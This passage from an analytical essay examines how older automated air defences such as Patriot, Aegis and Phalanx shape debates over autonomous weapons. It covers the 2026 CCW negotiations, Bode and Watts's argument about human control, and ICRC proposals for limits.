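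Sari is more concerned about networks. Earlier drafts required the parts of a weapon to be "functionally integrated", but the adopted text only requires them to operate together. Suppose an army connects a Patriot launcher from the 1990s to new sensors and to a program that selects targets. The components that make up the autonomous weapon may then change from one engagement to the next, and could include a radar that is not itself a weapon. Sari notes that such components might need a legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. That article covers the study, development, acquisition or adoption of a "new" weapon, so an unchanged system that a state acquired long ago needs no review. In that sense existing law already has a grandfathering rule, but connecting old equipment to a new network may end its exemption.

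In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) also raised a doubt about the word "identify". A government could say that a weapon that fires at anything above a certain speed detects its targets but does not identify them. Simple older defences would benefit most from that reading.

The report also no longer contains a rule on stocks. Under the December draft, states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that could not comply with the laws of war. They could keep a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures, but had to destroy these afterwards. The rule would have applied to existing weapons from the first day. On 3 September the chair removed what appears to be a later version of the clause. He told delegates that some could not accept the word "shall", which implied a treaty,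 while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, according to that day's United Nations transcript.

According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that references to human judgment and control set no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. A government that shares this view can accept the text without changing how its air defence crews work.

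### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. It did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already governs these weapons.

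*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) describes how the wording changed through the last night. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 gradually became one for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2:00 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the text before delegates still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

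The group of experts now has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended this as a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The decision leaves the status of existing weapons open. Paragraph 25 is a working description in a report, and any government that wants its air defences excluded can withhold consensus until the others agree. It may not need an exclusion, since a non-binding text would not require Patriot crews to change how they operate.

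### Bode and Watts on the role of practice

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, scholars of international relations, argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that armed forces had answered much of the question before diplomats took it up. The report was published by the University of Southern Denmark and Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns against armed drones. Bode and Watts used open sources to catalogue 28 air defence systems from around the world, recording which functions were automated and what was left for the operator to do. They then examined several well-known failures to see how operators and machines had worked together.

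Bode and Watts use "norm" to mean a shared understanding of what is appropriate. Scholars usually look for norms in treaties and public debate, but Bode and Watts think norms also grow out of practice, when engineers design a control panel, instructors train crews on it and commanders use it year after year without anyone objecting.

According to one account of air defence, armed forces responded to faster aircraft and missiles by automating detection and tracking, then the ranking of threats, and in some modes the decision to fire. The operator's job changed from aiming a weapon to supervising a computer. Each step looked like a technical improvement, so nobody had to defend the whole change in public. By the time the Geneva talks began, many armed forces regarded giving an operator a few seconds to veto a computer's choice as a normal form of human control.

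In a treaty, a phrase such as "meaningful human control" may therefore require very little. If governments agree to the phrase and then interpret it in line with existing practice, the veto will satisfy it. Bode and Watts consider that kind of control often meaningless. In their view, operators need to understand how the system chooses its targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation outside, and be able to question the machine's choice in the time available.

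Bode and Watts argue that the older air defence systems act as precedent without anyone having to cite them, because the systems have already changed what officials and diplomats regard as normal. This differs from US device law, where predicates have to be cited.

### What the operators could know and do

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because its criteria for such missiles were too broad. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so it had no link to the wider air defence network and its crew could not compare their screen with anyone else's. They had about a minute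 to decide, and they had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system.

Ten days later, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts that the officer in charge ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready. The crew could have prevented this only by remembering which mode the system was in.

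The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. The system had engaged nine ballistic missiles, apparently successfully, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many aircraft and so few missiles, even a classifier that mistook an aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000 would produce about four false alarms for nine real missiles. The board criticised Patriot's operating method, which was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks that did not come.

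On 8 January 2020 an Iranian crew with a Russian-made Tor missile system shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian forces were expecting an American attack. According to Iran's investigators, the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign it, so its display was wrong by more than 100 degrees and the airliner seemed to be approaching from another direction. The operator could not reach his command centre and fired without permission.

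Bode and Watts's conditions fit all three cases, since the operators had little time and knew little about what was happening in the sky. But the cases differ in how much automation contributed, and its role is clearest in the F/A-18 case. In the Tornado case, the computer misclassified the aircraft and a person acted on the classification. Over Tehran, by Iran's account, people misaligned the launcher, misjudged the aircraft and decided to fire, mistakes that a crew with a much older and simpler system could also have made.

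The same is true of an earlier case that Bode and Watts discuss. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, equipped with Aegis, shot down Iran Air flight 655 on the order of the ship's captain, killing 290 people. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported it descending toward the ship.

### From air defence to loitering munitions

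The practice might do little harm as a precedent if it were confined to shooting down missiles. Bode and Watts's *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023) examines whether it is spreading to loitering munitions, which are armed drones that wait over an area for a target and then crash into it. The report catalogues 24 of them and looks closely at three: the Israeli Harpy, the Russian KUB and the Turkish Kargu-2.

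The Harpy attacks radars, which are military objects with a recognisable signal. Later models can attack a much wider range of targets, including vehicles and people, and armed forces have used loitering munitions in towns. Manufacturers usually say that an operator approves each attack, but Bode and Watts found that some of these weapons appeared technically able to attack without approval. If so, human control depends on a setting or on the user's policy. They see the same pattern as in air defence, where less human involvement has become normal through use, but in attacks that last longer and cover more ground.

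In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), Bode applies similar reasoning to AI that recommends targets or courses of action to commanders. A person still makes the decision, but may lack the time or knowledge to challenge the recommendation. Such programs are usually not weapons, so a treaty on autonomous weapons could fail to cover them unless they count as part of a larger combination under wording like paragraph 25.

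### Testing the argument

Bode and Watts trace what armed forces have done and infer from it what those forces came to regard as acceptable. They do not measure approval decisions, so their work cannot show that any government approved a new weapon sooner, or with fewer tests, because an older one existed. The catalogue shows that automation is widespread in air defence, but not that early systems made later ones acceptable, because faster missiles could have led each armed force to automate independently. Bode and Watts selected the incidents because they were failures, so the incidents cannot be used to estimate a rate of error.

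A comparison within the US forces also complicates the argument. Scharre describes Aegis crews who set detailed rules for each situation and normally keep the most automatic mode switched off, while Patriot crews in 2003 relied on automation far more. Both systems date from the 1980s and can fire by themselves, so if automation alone determined what people regarded as normal, the two services should have developed more similar habits. Bode and Watts could fairly answer that practice includes training, and that Patriot's training is what they criticise. If so, better training could also change the norm back.

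Stronger evidence would come from documents in which officials accept less human control in a new weapon and give an older one as the reason. Governments keep most such documents secret. What they say in public about older weapons serves at least three purposes, only one of which is to win acceptance for something new:

- Russia has defended the weapons it has. In working papers for the group in the late 2010s, it objected to putting existing highly automated systems in a special category that needed immediate restrictions, and argued that their automation helps them hit the right targets and so comply with the law.
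- France and the United Kingdom narrowed the definition. Their wording kept current weapons out of the discussion without claiming that those weapons justified anything.
- The United States has used accepted technology to argue for more autonomy. Its 2018 working paper on humanitarian benefits cited existing practice, such as munitions that home in on a target or deactivate themselves, in support of the claim that emerging autonomous functions could reduce harm to civilians.

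The American paper comes closest to a precedent argument, but it relies on a general benefit and does not use the existence of Phalanx to justify approving a particular weapon. The French and British definitions could even weaken a later precedent argument, because a government that has insisted for years that Phalanx is not autonomous cannot easily cite it as proof that autonomous weapons are safe.

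### Old systems as a model for limits

Long experience with air defences can also support a more favourable conclusion. *Balancing the lopsided debate on autonomous weapon systems*, published in an Australian think tank's The Strategist, objects to treating autonomous weapons as if they did not exist yet, because people can then only speculate about their effects. Existing systems with limited autonomy allow some generalisations. The use of a ship's gun that fires for a few seconds at missiles over open sea, with a sailor ready to stop it, is fairly good evidence that a state can use an autonomous weapon lawfully in those conditions.

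The ICRC draws on the same experience to argue for restrictions. In its 2021 position, it noted that armed forces mostly used autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, for short periods, in places with few civilians and under supervision. It proposed turning these practices into binding rules. States would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects are too unpredictable. They would limit all others by type of target, duration, area and scale, restrict them to situations without civilians, and require that a person can supervise them and intervene in time.

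In August 2026, ICRC (2026) again called for a ban on targeting people and for limiting other autonomous weapons to striking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or radars. This would rule out a bridge that an army happens to be using. In its comments on the group's draft, ICRC (2026) also insisted that states must not weaken the definition or reduce its scope. That fits with using old systems as a model, because rules based on how navies use Phalanx need a definition that includes it.

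Under such rules, an older system is a precedent only for weapons used within the same limits. Phalanx's record could support a new gun that defends a ship against missiles, but not a drone that searches a city for six hours. Fixed limits also avoid the gradual drift that can occur with medical devices.

The limits depend on the machine recognising its targets correctly. In March 2003 the Patriot battery was meant to fire at missiles, which are military objects. It killed the Tornado's crew because its computer had classified their aircraft as a missile. A restriction to military objects would not have saved them. A restriction on using the automatic classification in airspace full of friendly aircraft might have, but the army would have had to accept a greater risk from real missiles.
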